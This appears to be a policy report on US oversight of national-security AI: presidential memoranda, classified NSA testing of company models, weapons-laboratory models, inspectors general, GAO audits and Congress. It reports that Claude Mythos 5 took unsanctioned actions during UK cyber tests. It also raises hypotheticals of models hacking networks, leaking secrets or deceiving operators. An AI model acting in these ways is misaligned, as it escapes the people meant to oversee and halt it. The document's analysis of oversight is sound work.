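| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense Secretary | 3 September | no public sign of a new text |
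| Classified annex | not stated | 3 September | unclear, and secret if issued |
| AI risk management and assurance strategy | Director of National Intelligence, Defense Secretary and NSA director | 3 October | unclear |
| Standard TEVV methods | Defense Secretary, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | unclear |

The memorandum required only that the two October documents be sent to White House officials for review before publication, so both could have been submitted on time and still be unpublished. It also allows testing methods to be classified, with publication only "where appropriate".

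The governance policy matters most for the laboratories, because it could restore much of what the framework required. It must be as consistent as is appropriate with the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which requires civilian agencies to have impact assessments, testing before deployment and human oversight for high-impact AI. However, the policy is to cover the "use" of AI in national security systems, a term that may exclude training. After the policy appears, the Secretary of Energy must update the department's own policies, but has no fixed deadline.

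A second directive, issued a week after NSPM-11, reorganised the committee that helps write this policy. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), or NSPM-12, gives committee seats to the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the budget office and the NSA. The Energy Department is not a member or a named source of advisers, although the committee can add others. An AI policy for classified networks could therefore reflect military and intelligence needs better than those of a laboratory that trains models on nuclear data.

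NSPM-12 also requires new standards for reporting incidents on these systems. The NSA director was to propose reporting thresholds by 11 August, after which the committee had 60 days to adopt them and agencies had another 60 to apply them. If the thresholds covered harmful actions by a model, NSPM-12 would fill one of the gaps in NSPM-11. Agencies must also keep inventories of their national security systems, but the minimum requirement is a count, which would not show which systems run AI.

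Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in the Pentagon's weapons. It does not bind NNSA, and a language model that helps design a warhead is not itself a weapon system. The directive is still a useful comparison because its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to review covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that testers must also show that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the review before development for an internally built model.

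Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a 90-day rewrite would weaken these checks. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of shorter testing and reduced human judgement. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that poorly reviewed weapons could hit friendly forces and that an adversary might manipulate them into doing so. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

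Horowitz's point is convincing for a missile that misses its target, since the military would notice and care. The incentive is weaker for a language model that is useful every day and occasionally reveals a secret. The revision could also extend the directive to more software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole process of finding and striking a target as a weapon system, which could bring the models that guide that process under the senior reviews. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers tighter definitions to a complete rewrite.

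### Faster adoption and weaker safeguards

The administration's main argument is that agencies need to adopt AI faster. In its fact sheet, it blames NSM-25 for burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and for leaving the military dependent on single vendors. NSPM-11 directs agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Delay also harms safety, because an agency that takes a year to approve a model will be using one with known faults that the vendor has since fixed.

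This argument is strongest for unchanged commercial models. If a laboratory has trained a model further on secret data, skipping new tests would save time, but the laboratory would not know what the training had changed. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and does not require laboratories to skip these tests. However, it sets deadlines for faster procurement but none for testing a particular model.

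The privacy group EPIC criticised NSPM-11 four days after the signing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC argues that the memorandum promises to respect civil liberties but discards a framework with concrete steps for agencies and gives them little idea how to keep that promise. EPIC also objects to wording about the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens.

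A defender could reply that the memorandum separately requires agencies to follow the Constitution, without limiting that duty to citizens, and that no presidential memorandum can reduce constitutional rights. The governance policy, which was not due for another three months when EPIC wrote, could also supply the missing steps. EPIC's judgement was therefore early but not wrong, because the framework's protections ended immediately and their replacement had only been promised. For weapons laboratories, the greater loss is probably the separate reviewer and the duty to reject a system whose risks outweighed its benefits, because warhead design rarely involves decisions about individual people.

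Nguyen and Horowitz are more favourable, for different reasons. Nguyen thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He says the Biden approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies. This contrast describes the change for company models, but it is smaller for the government's own systems, because NSM-25 had already left agencies to evaluate the AI they were considering for national security use.

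Horowitz finds "more continuity than change" in the policy itself. His main doubt is whether people will trust this White House to carry it out, and he argues that accountability works only if those in charge respect institutional checks. This concern matters because a text this general depends unusually heavily on the people applying it, even if supporters could answer that he is criticizing an administration that the text will outlast. Horowitz and Nguyen both want Congress to act, and Nguyen would have it fund independent evaluation and put the main safeguards into law.

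### Thresholds, outside review and the power to halt

NSPM-11 sets no capability threshold. It directs agencies to obtain "frontier models" but does not define them, and its assurance duties are the same for a scheduling tool as for a model that can break into computer networks. This prevents laboratories from escaping those duties by staying below a computing threshold, as they can under California's SB 53. But it also means that no level of capability requires a laboratory to go beyond ordinary quality checks and test a model for hacking or deception, or to tighten its security.

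The public text also does not require anyone outside the laboratory or its agency to review an internally built model. White House officials are to review the testing methods, not the results for each model. The memorandum mentions joint exercises in which experts attack AI systems to find weaknesses, but these are part of partnerships to protect private companies' technology. It proposes a test range for national security AI, subject to funding, and does not specify whether agencies must use it. An outside team could test a successor to Chandler there, but the laboratories could also test it themselves and send NNSA a summary.

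Several officials could order a halt. The Secretary of Energy and the NNSA Administrator can direct the laboratories to stop work, and the laboratories can switch off their own machines. Under NSPM-12, the NSA director can also issue an emergency directive for any lawful action on a national security system, including one that a contractor runs, if there is a substantial threat to information security. The director could use this power more easily against a model that was leaking secrets or attacking a network than against one that had only shown in tests that it could.

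The public text of NSPM-11 does not require any of these officials to act on a particular test result. If the three laboratories discovered halfway through training that a larger successor to Chandler could hack other systems, the text would not require them to stop training or even to tell the Secretary. The classified annex may contain such requirements, along with thresholds and outside reviewers, but the public cannot know whether it does.

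## Classified government testing of company models under Executive Order 14409

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before signing NSPM-11. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Most of the order is about defending computer systems, but Section 3 sets up testing of private companies' models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

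### How a company's model gets tested

The order required the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to create a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" within 60 days. A model that reaches a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could guide someone through building a nuclear weapon or growing a pathogen would not be covered unless it also met that threshold.

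The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials. Read literally, the order lets the director decide where the threshold lies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* interprets this as including the power to decide which models reach the threshold, and the order names nobody else to do so. Developers cannot opt out of designation (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". The NSA can presumably run its benchmark on any model the public can use, but it needs the developer's help to test a model before release.

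This help is voluntary. A participating developer lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, which is earlier than the public release often cited in news reports. A draft in May included a period of at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, chiefly to help secure critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The order sets no criteria for this choice.

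The section also cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days after the signing, though, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Anthropic. It gave the company 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group suing for records. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. That same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to a small group of partners at the government's request.

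The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the scheme voluntary in name only, though the think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The main argument is persuasive, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best models in 90 minutes will find it hard to refuse a request. Export controls can't stop a model that a weapons laboratory keeps on its own network in the same way, because they govern what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals.

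### What the August framework added

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not reveal its contents. Most public information about it comes from people who attended or heard about a White House briefing for companies on 4 August. According to a second report that day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

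During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several parts of the administration take part. Employees would have limited access. Protect Democracy understands this to mean the company's own employees. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment for a month, which few other rules do. But officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release, and by then a company may have been using earlier versions internally for months.

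OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the text and asked to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports this, citing Politico, and adds that the White House was still deciding the roles of CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

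Officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Defense One reported in August that the NSA was in extensive talks with developers, but the agency's deputy director did not disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

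### Does the order apply to models the government builds?

Executive Order 14409 does not mention models built inside government weapons and security laboratories. Its benchmark is for "AI models" in general, so the NSA could run it on a laboratory's model, and the director could designate that model as covered. The designation would have no further effect, because the remaining steps belong to a framework "with AI developers", who give the federal government access to a model before they release it to others. The government already controls a laboratory's model, and if the laboratory never plans to release it, the 30-day period would never begin.

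A lawyer could argue that Livermore's contractor is an AI developer, since the order does not define the term and the contractor is a private company. Even if that argument succeeded, the contractor would only be invited to take part. NNSA could instead require the laboratories to submit their models to the NSA's benchmark, and the order would not prevent this. There is no public evidence that NNSA has done so.

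One part of the order clearly applies to the laboratories. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of the systems the committee oversees, which include classified laboratory networks. Better defences make a model's weights harder to steal but do not show how the model behaves.

The exclusion of open models also limits what the laboratories can learn about the models they start from. The base models in the Chandler trials, Llama and Nemotron, have open weights, so the framework would not cover them or a more powerful open successor. OpenAI's models on Venado are closed, and a future one might go through the review before it reached Los Alamos, but the order does not require the NSA to share its findings with agencies that use the model.

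### The laboratories as testers

NNSA and its laboratories were testing company models long before the order. NNSA began a formal partnership with Anthropic in February 2024, and that year NNSA experts questioned Claude in a Top Secret environment to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. A company cannot run this test alone because its uncleared staff are not allowed to know which correct answers are secret, so they cannot tell a dangerous answer from a harmless or mistaken one.

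Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not publish the results and that NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. NNSA did, however, draw up a list of nuclear warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build a classifier. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

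In July 2024, Los Alamos announced a study with OpenAI of how much GPT-4o could help people with practical biology laboratory work, such as growing cells or inserting foreign genes into them. The researchers chose harmless tasks that use some of the same skills as dangerous ones. They planned to involve both novices and experts, and to give the model images and audio as well as text. This kind of study can show whether a model's advice helps people do laboratory work, which a written exam of the model can't measure.

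That November the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formed a task force on national security testing. Its members included the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The new agreements allow tests in classified environments (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

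The June order then made the NSA the central tester. As Axios reported, the order does not mention CAISI, although the director of CAISI's parent body is among those consulted. It also does not name the Energy Department, which could take part only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate". NNSA's nonproliferation budget still pays for nuclear evaluation methods, but neither the order nor the public text of NSPM-11 requires anyone to run such tests on a new model.

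Los Alamos now runs OpenAI's models on Venado, so it depends on a company whose products it has tested. NNSA sent Anthropic stop-work orders in early 2026 during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. It is unclear whether those orders halted the nuclear tests of Anthropic's models, or whether testing resumed after a court suspended the government's measures.

The laboratories already have much of what a tester would need for a state-built model, including cleared specialists, isolated computers and people who can recognise a weapons secret even when it is reworded. With Claude, they tested whether a public model knew or revealed too much. But a model for warhead designers is supposed to have that knowledge, so its test has to establish whether the model withholds it from users who are not entitled to it. The NSA's cyber benchmark would not establish this either, though it would be useful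 for a laboratory that planned to let a model operate other software.

### Who checks the tester

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, no outside expert could notice. A supporter could reply that the NSA understands hacking better than almost anyone and that the order makes its director consult several other offices, but consultation is a weak check if those offices do not run their own tests.

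The NSA also uses the models it judges. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use that access. It was already using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test American military networks and to assess how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One summarises. This experience probably makes the agency's staff better testers, but it also means that a model with alarming hacking skills is valuable to them. The order calls for limits on how the government may use a model it receives for review. These limits could stop the NSA from turning a test copy into an operational tool, but they are not public.

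The federation proposes that FFRDCs assess the models while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. It suggests four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, which would keep the extra cost and delay manageable. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI companies and have no stake in whether a company's model is designated as covered.

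This plan is reasonable for company models, but one of the four is a poor choice for checking the NSA. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, so the centre's researchers would be evaluating their own sponsor's work.

The plan has a larger problem with government models, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are also FFRDCs. They trained Chandler, and their sponsor, NNSA, paid for it. FFRDC status keeps an assessor away from commercial money, but when the government is the developer, the assessor's funding comes from the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these centres as dependent on federal support and lists independent, objective advice among their presumed benefits. A centre can depend on its sponsor and still give it objective advice about someone else's product,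 but objectivity is much harder when the centre built the model or its sponsor badly wants it.

The weapons laboratories could not test Chandler for one another, since all three took part. An FFRDC with a different sponsor, such as Lincoln Laboratory, would be more independent, but its testers would still need the Energy Department's permission to see nuclear weapons data. The department could therefore influence the review by deciding who got access and how much they saw. Some Pentagon-sponsored centres also develop AI. A sound rule would therefore exclude, for each model, any assessor that had helped build it, intended to use it, or depended on the office that paid for it.

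The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a new federally funded research and development center at the Commerce Department to measure and evaluate models. It would be a more independent candidate because it would not answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration or the Pentagon, but it would start without nuclear expertise.

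### A published test for comparison

Outsiders know far more about Britain's cybersecurity tests of Claude Mythos 5 than about any review under Executive Order 14409. The UK AI Security Institute reported publicly that the model had taken unsanctioned actions during the tests in August, and Anthropic followed with its own analysis.

Readers can also see a weakness in the testers' method, which left internet access on and so helped make the incident possible. If the NSA made a similar choice, its staff might reconsider it, but nobody outside the agency would know to ask. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly complains that hidden evaluations leave outsiders unable to tell a mistake in implementation from a problem with the model.

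| What outsiders can learn | UK tests of Claude Mythos 5 | Review under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the testers examined | yes | no |
| What the model had to do | cybersecurity tasks on a simulated network | only that it concerns cyber capability |
| Weaknesses in the setup | internet access left on | no |
| How many runs went wrong | nine of 43 | no |
| What the testers changed afterwards | open internet access no longer standard | no |

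Publication has limits too. Most outsiders could not repeat the British tests because they lack the institute's simulated network and its access to the model, so they have to trust that the institute and the company described the runs accurately. They can still compare the two accounts and check whether the conclusions follow. An incident report also contains more about what went wrong than about the model's full capabilities.

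Published findings can also reach other users of a model. If a tester publicly warned that a new OpenAI model was dangerously good at hacking, Los Alamos could take that into account before connecting the model to other software on Venado. The same warning in a classified NSA report would help Los Alamos only if the NSA shared it with the lab.

### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy makes the tests better. Campus Technology notes that detailed offensive benchmarks could give attackers a guide for improving their own systems. A list of the answers NNSA considers dangerous would also help a weapons programme. Companies will hesitate to hand over an unreleased model unless officials protect their trade secrets.

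These reasons justify hiding test questions, attack methods and some scores, but they do not explain why the White House withholds the framework itself. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy quotes a White House official as saying that even if materials are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The group requested the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September after receiving no records. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump officials also told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its own model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The pause removed a source of published American evaluations just as the classified system was starting.

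Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the attack tests classified but publishing a simple computing or capability screen, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. A developer might then design a model to fall just below the threshold. Officials could reduce that problem by updating the screen and reserving the right to test a model that seemed more dangerous than its score indicated. In a letter on 3 August, five Democratic senators similarly asked for an unclassified account of the system, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

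An appeal requires someone who wants to make one. If the NSA misjudges a company's model, the company has a commercial reason to object. Anthropic, for example, responded publicly to the British report. By contrast, the builders, testers and owners of a model like Chandler would all work for the government or its contractors, and secrecy rules would bind everyone who knew the results.

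## Inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and Congress

A weapons laboratory that trains a model for its own use has no customers or competitors to object if it tests the model badly. Inspectors general, auditors at the Government Accountability Office and members of Congress are the people outside the project with a legal right to ask questions. An inspector general works inside a department, audits and investigates it, and reports to both the department's head and Congress. None of the three builds the models or runs the programmes that pay for them, so they are more independent than a laboratory's own reviewers or its sponsor.

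### How an inspector general works

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 inspectors general whose posts Congress created. The Energy Department's inspector general covers NNSA, the three weapons laboratories and the contractors that run them. The Pentagon and the NSA each have one, and another covers intelligence programmes under the Director of National Intelligence. The President appoints all four with the Senate's consent.

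Under the U.S. Code, the President must choose inspectors general for their integrity and their ability in fields such as accounting, auditing, law, public administration or investigations. The list dates from a 1978 law and does not include computing or engineering. But inspectors general hire their own staff, so an office with enough money could recruit people who know how to test an AI model.

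An inspector general works under the general supervision of the department's head, who normally may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. The office has direct access to the department's records, can put witnesses under oath and has its own line in the federal budget. If the President asks Congress for less than the inspector general wanted, the budget must show both figures, along with any comment from the inspector general that the lower amount would "substantially inhibit" the work. The Energy Department's inspector general could use this right to object to the 14 per cent cut proposed for 2027.

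An audit covers a whole programme. In Chandler's case, it could check whether the three laboratories followed the memorandum under which they share weights. An inspection is narrower and requires less documentation, so it might cover only how Los Alamos stores old copies of the model. An investigation concerns a person, such as an employee who may have copied the weights, and can lead to prosecution.

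The Energy, Defense and NSA inspectors general must post most finished reports online within three days of sending them to the agency, but not classified material. They also send Congress a twice-yearly summary that lists recommendations the agency has not carried out. An inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem must report it immediately to the agency's head, who must send the report, known as a "seven-day letter", to Congress unaltered within seven days. If a laboratory hid a model's break-in to another network, that would be an obvious case for such a letter.

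### When officials can block an inquiry

The heads of the national security agencies can keep inspectors general away from some secrets. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* lets the Secretary of Energy deny the inspector general access to intelligence and to Restricted Data, which includes nuclear weapons design. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* puts the Pentagon's inspector general under the Secretary of Defense's direct control for any audit that needs operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets, and lets the Secretary prohibit the audit altogether. The Director of National Intelligence has a similar power under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, as does the director of the CIA over that agency's inspector general.

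| Who can block | What they can block | Required finding | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Energy | access to Restricted Data, nuclear safeguards information and intelligence | necessary to protect national security or prevent significant harm to it | Secretary tells the inspector general within 7 days, who tells Congress within 30 more |
| Defense Secretary | audits, investigations, subpoenas and access that involve listed kinds of secrets | necessary to preserve national security interests | inspector general reports within 30 days; Secretary gives reasons within 30 more |
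| Director of National Intelligence | any inquiry by the intelligence community's inspector general | necessary to protect vital national security interests | Director gives reasons within 7 days |

When an official blocks an inquiry, Congress learns of the decision afterwards and cannot veto it. Members can question the official or change the law, but the inquiry stays blocked in the meantime.

The Energy Department's provision matters most for Chandler. It allows the Secretary to withhold material from auditors but not to cancel an audit. That material would probably include a model trained on Restricted Data. The Secretary could let auditors read the contract, the memorandum and the unclassified test plans but deny them access to the model. The auditors could then establish that a test took place, but not whether the model reveals weapons secrets.

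Using this power has a political drawback, since the Secretary must give written reasons and the notice might alert Congress to a model it had not known about. The intelligence community's inspector general has an additional protection, because a document's classification level or placement in a restricted compartment does not alone justify withholding it. To block an inquiry, the Director of National Intelligence would therefore have to invoke the formal power and explain why.

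### The dismissals of 2025

The President can also remove an inspector general. The law requires the President to give both chambers of Congress detailed, case-specific reasons at least 30 days beforehand (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without this notice, most of them on a single night in January 2025. The 18 included those at the Energy and Defense Departments. Trump told reporters that he did not know them but that some people thought some were unfair or "not doing their job".

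Several of the removed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge agreed that the removals were improper but did not order the government to reinstate them, because the President could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. The notice requirement therefore gives Congress a month to object but does not protect an inspector general whom the President is determined to remove.

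Congress could try to require good cause for removing inspectors general, as it already does for the Postal Service's. That looks riskier since the June 2026 ruling reported in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026). A court might treat inspectors general differently because they investigate and recommend but do not make policy. Even so, any new protection would probably face a legal challenge.

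The Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as the intelligence community's inspector general in October 2025, but the Congressional Research Service reports that inspector general vacancies across the government remained high in 2025 and 2026. When a post is empty, an acting inspector general runs the office with the same legal powers. Some inspectors general and their staff have told GAO that acting officials are no less independent, because they are usually career employees. Critics worry that an acting official who wants the permanent job has a reason not to embarrass the agency's head.

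Some inspector general offices issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to an early analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites. The law requires inspectors general to do certain work each year, such as auditing their departments' accounts. An office that is losing staff would probably first drop optional work, such as reviewing a laboratory's language model.

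### What inspectors general and GAO have found about AI

The Pentagon's inspector general has done much of the public oversight work on military AI. In 2020 the inspector general found that AI projects had not consistently protected their data. A 2022 report covered Project Maven, which identifies objects in images and video. It examined how officials monitored the contracts but did not examine how often the software was wrong. In November 2024 the inspector general found that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan to carry out its AI strategy. The delay left responsibilities unclear and caused confusion between that office and the department's chief information officer.

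These findings can improve safety, because stolen training data and unclear responsibilities are dangerous. But the auditors examined records and management, and did not try to find out whether a model would deceive its operators, reveal a secret or misuse its access to other software.

The Pentagon's basic financial problems also take up auditors' time. *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in November the inspector general ranked combating fraud and getting a clean financial audit among the department's most pressing challenges, days after the Pentagon failed its ninth consecutive audit.

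There is no public sign that the Energy Department's inspector general has audited Chandler or OpenAI's models on Venado, though the office may have done a classified audit.

GAO has also concentrated on management. In April 2026, its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that agencies collect and apply lessons from earlier AI purchases. An earlier GAO audit found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI activities left out classified ones. The Pentagon is also exempt from the requirement to submit an inventory of AI uses, as GAO notes, so even a count of its systems depends largely on what it chooses to collect.

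### GAO's audit of Responsible AI at the Pentagon

GAO's most relevant audit is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A Senate committee requested the audit in 2024. It did not cover NNSA, but it is the best public evidence of what happens when auditors examine AI safeguards inside a national security agency.

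The Pentagon's Responsible AI effort began with five ethical principles adopted in February 2020. One requires AI to be "governable", which includes being able to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. This comes close to the worry about scheming, although the principle predates the current generation of models. A 2022 plan set out 64 lines of work for putting the principles into practice, of which 29 were still unfinished by April 2026.

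In January 2026 Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that changed the meaning of responsible AI. It now means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy also made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. GAO describes the wording about usage policies as a clarification, but the earlier documents described how the department should build, test and control a system, whereas the new condition concerns the vendor's rules for its customers. An untested model could meet that condition. The 2020 principles may still apply, but the strategy directed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

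That officer sets policy for Responsible AI, while the military services and defence agencies carry it out. Until August 2025 the officer reported to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-highest official. The officer now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who led the negotiations over Anthropic's usage limits. The change may help the office influence projects early, but it also puts the main overseer of AI safeguards under an official whose job is to develop new technology quickly.

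GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, ranging from automatic target recognition to AI agents. The ten included the military services, Cyber Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the main answers. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, the six broad areas of work it set in 2021.

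GAO acknowledged that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are across the Pentagon. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because someone responsible for a system ought to know whether anyone will monitor it in use. However, nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

The Marine Corps reported that the Defense Department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). If the Marine Corps' experience is common, the tools are missing from the networks where the fewest outsiders can notice a problem. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics.

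The survey closed in August 2025, four months before GenAI.mil offered commercial chatbots across the military, but GAO updated its descriptions of the ten cases until March 2026. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026 and that the true number was probably higher. This count is a poor measure of risk because a chatbot open to the whole department might appear as one entry, the same as a tool for ten analysts.

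Many of the problems GAO found were in basic administration. The Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During this time, four parts of the department had problems that they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had difficulty learning from others' practices while it built its own oversight structure. The council now meets again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

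The office's Responsible AI staff had ten authorised positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. Officials thought it unlikely that the others would be filled while the office was restructuring. Three people cannot closely follow 378 uses. They could still write common rules and tools for the services, but the services have to do most of the work, which makes the council more important.

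GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email, and both recommendations remain open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, because the Pentagon does not always act on what it agrees to. For example, it had partly agreed to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. It sent a plan in August 2024, but by September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

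### How Congress oversees classified AI

GAO can recommend changes, but Congress can require them or refuse to pay for a project. The House and Senate armed services committees authorise NNSA and Pentagon programmes, and the appropriations committees fund them. The intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, including the Energy Department's intelligence office. If Sandia trained a model for weapons work and then lent it to an intelligence agency, different committees could each see only part of its history.

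Special access programs have their own reporting rules. The NNSA Administrator must report every year on the agency's special access programs to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. Before starting a new one, the Administrator must notify the committees and wait 30 days. If the Administrator decides that including a program in the report would harm national security, the information can go to just eight people, the chair and the senior minority-party member of each of the four committees. The Pentagon follows similar rules.

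These eight members can ask about the most secret work in the government, and the waiting period gives them a chance to object before the work begins. But they cannot consult AI researchers who lack access, and few of their own staff are likely to have it. The rules apply to programs rather than the technology inside them, so a laboratory that added a language model to an existing program would not necessarily have to send a new notice. The yearly reports cover topics such as cost and milestones, so members would have to know to ask whether anyone had tested the model.

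The number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Fortune (2026) cites. Michael said at an event that the Pentagon now uses AI to write such reports much faster. This could free officials for more useful work, but if a language model helps write a report on an AI programme, committee staff will want to know which official checked it against the records.

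The armed services committees set AI policy mainly through the annual defence authorisation act. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to create a team for assessing and overseeing AI models, with a common assessment framework due by June 2027. It also sets up a steering committee on the long-term effects of advanced AI, including systems that could match or exceed human intelligence. The Pentagon must also tell Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. The intelligence authorisation act, which is part of the same law, directs the NSA's AI Security Center to prepare guidance on defending advanced AI from theft by foreign states.

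The assessment framework could become the most useful of these because it would give auditors a common standard for the Pentagon's models. It does not automatically apply to NNSA, but the same annual act authorises NNSA's programmes, so the committees could extend the framework to the weapons laboratories with a short amendment. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would ban AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, but this would not affect the training and testing of models like Chandler.

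Members of Congress can act without a general law. Both chambers have already turned down the large Genesis request. Members could also make funding for a successor to Chandler conditional on an independent test and receive the results in classified form. That condition would probably influence a laboratory more than another required report.

### Reporting a concern from inside a laboratory

Auditors and committees often depend on insiders to tell them where to look. A 1999 law protects employees in the Energy Department's defence programmes, including laboratory contractors' staff, from retaliation for certain disclosures. They may give classified information to the inspector general, to the FBI, or to members and cleared staff of the congressional committees that oversee the programme. The law does not protect disclosures to a journalist, an outside AI researcher or a colleague who is not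 authorised to see the information.

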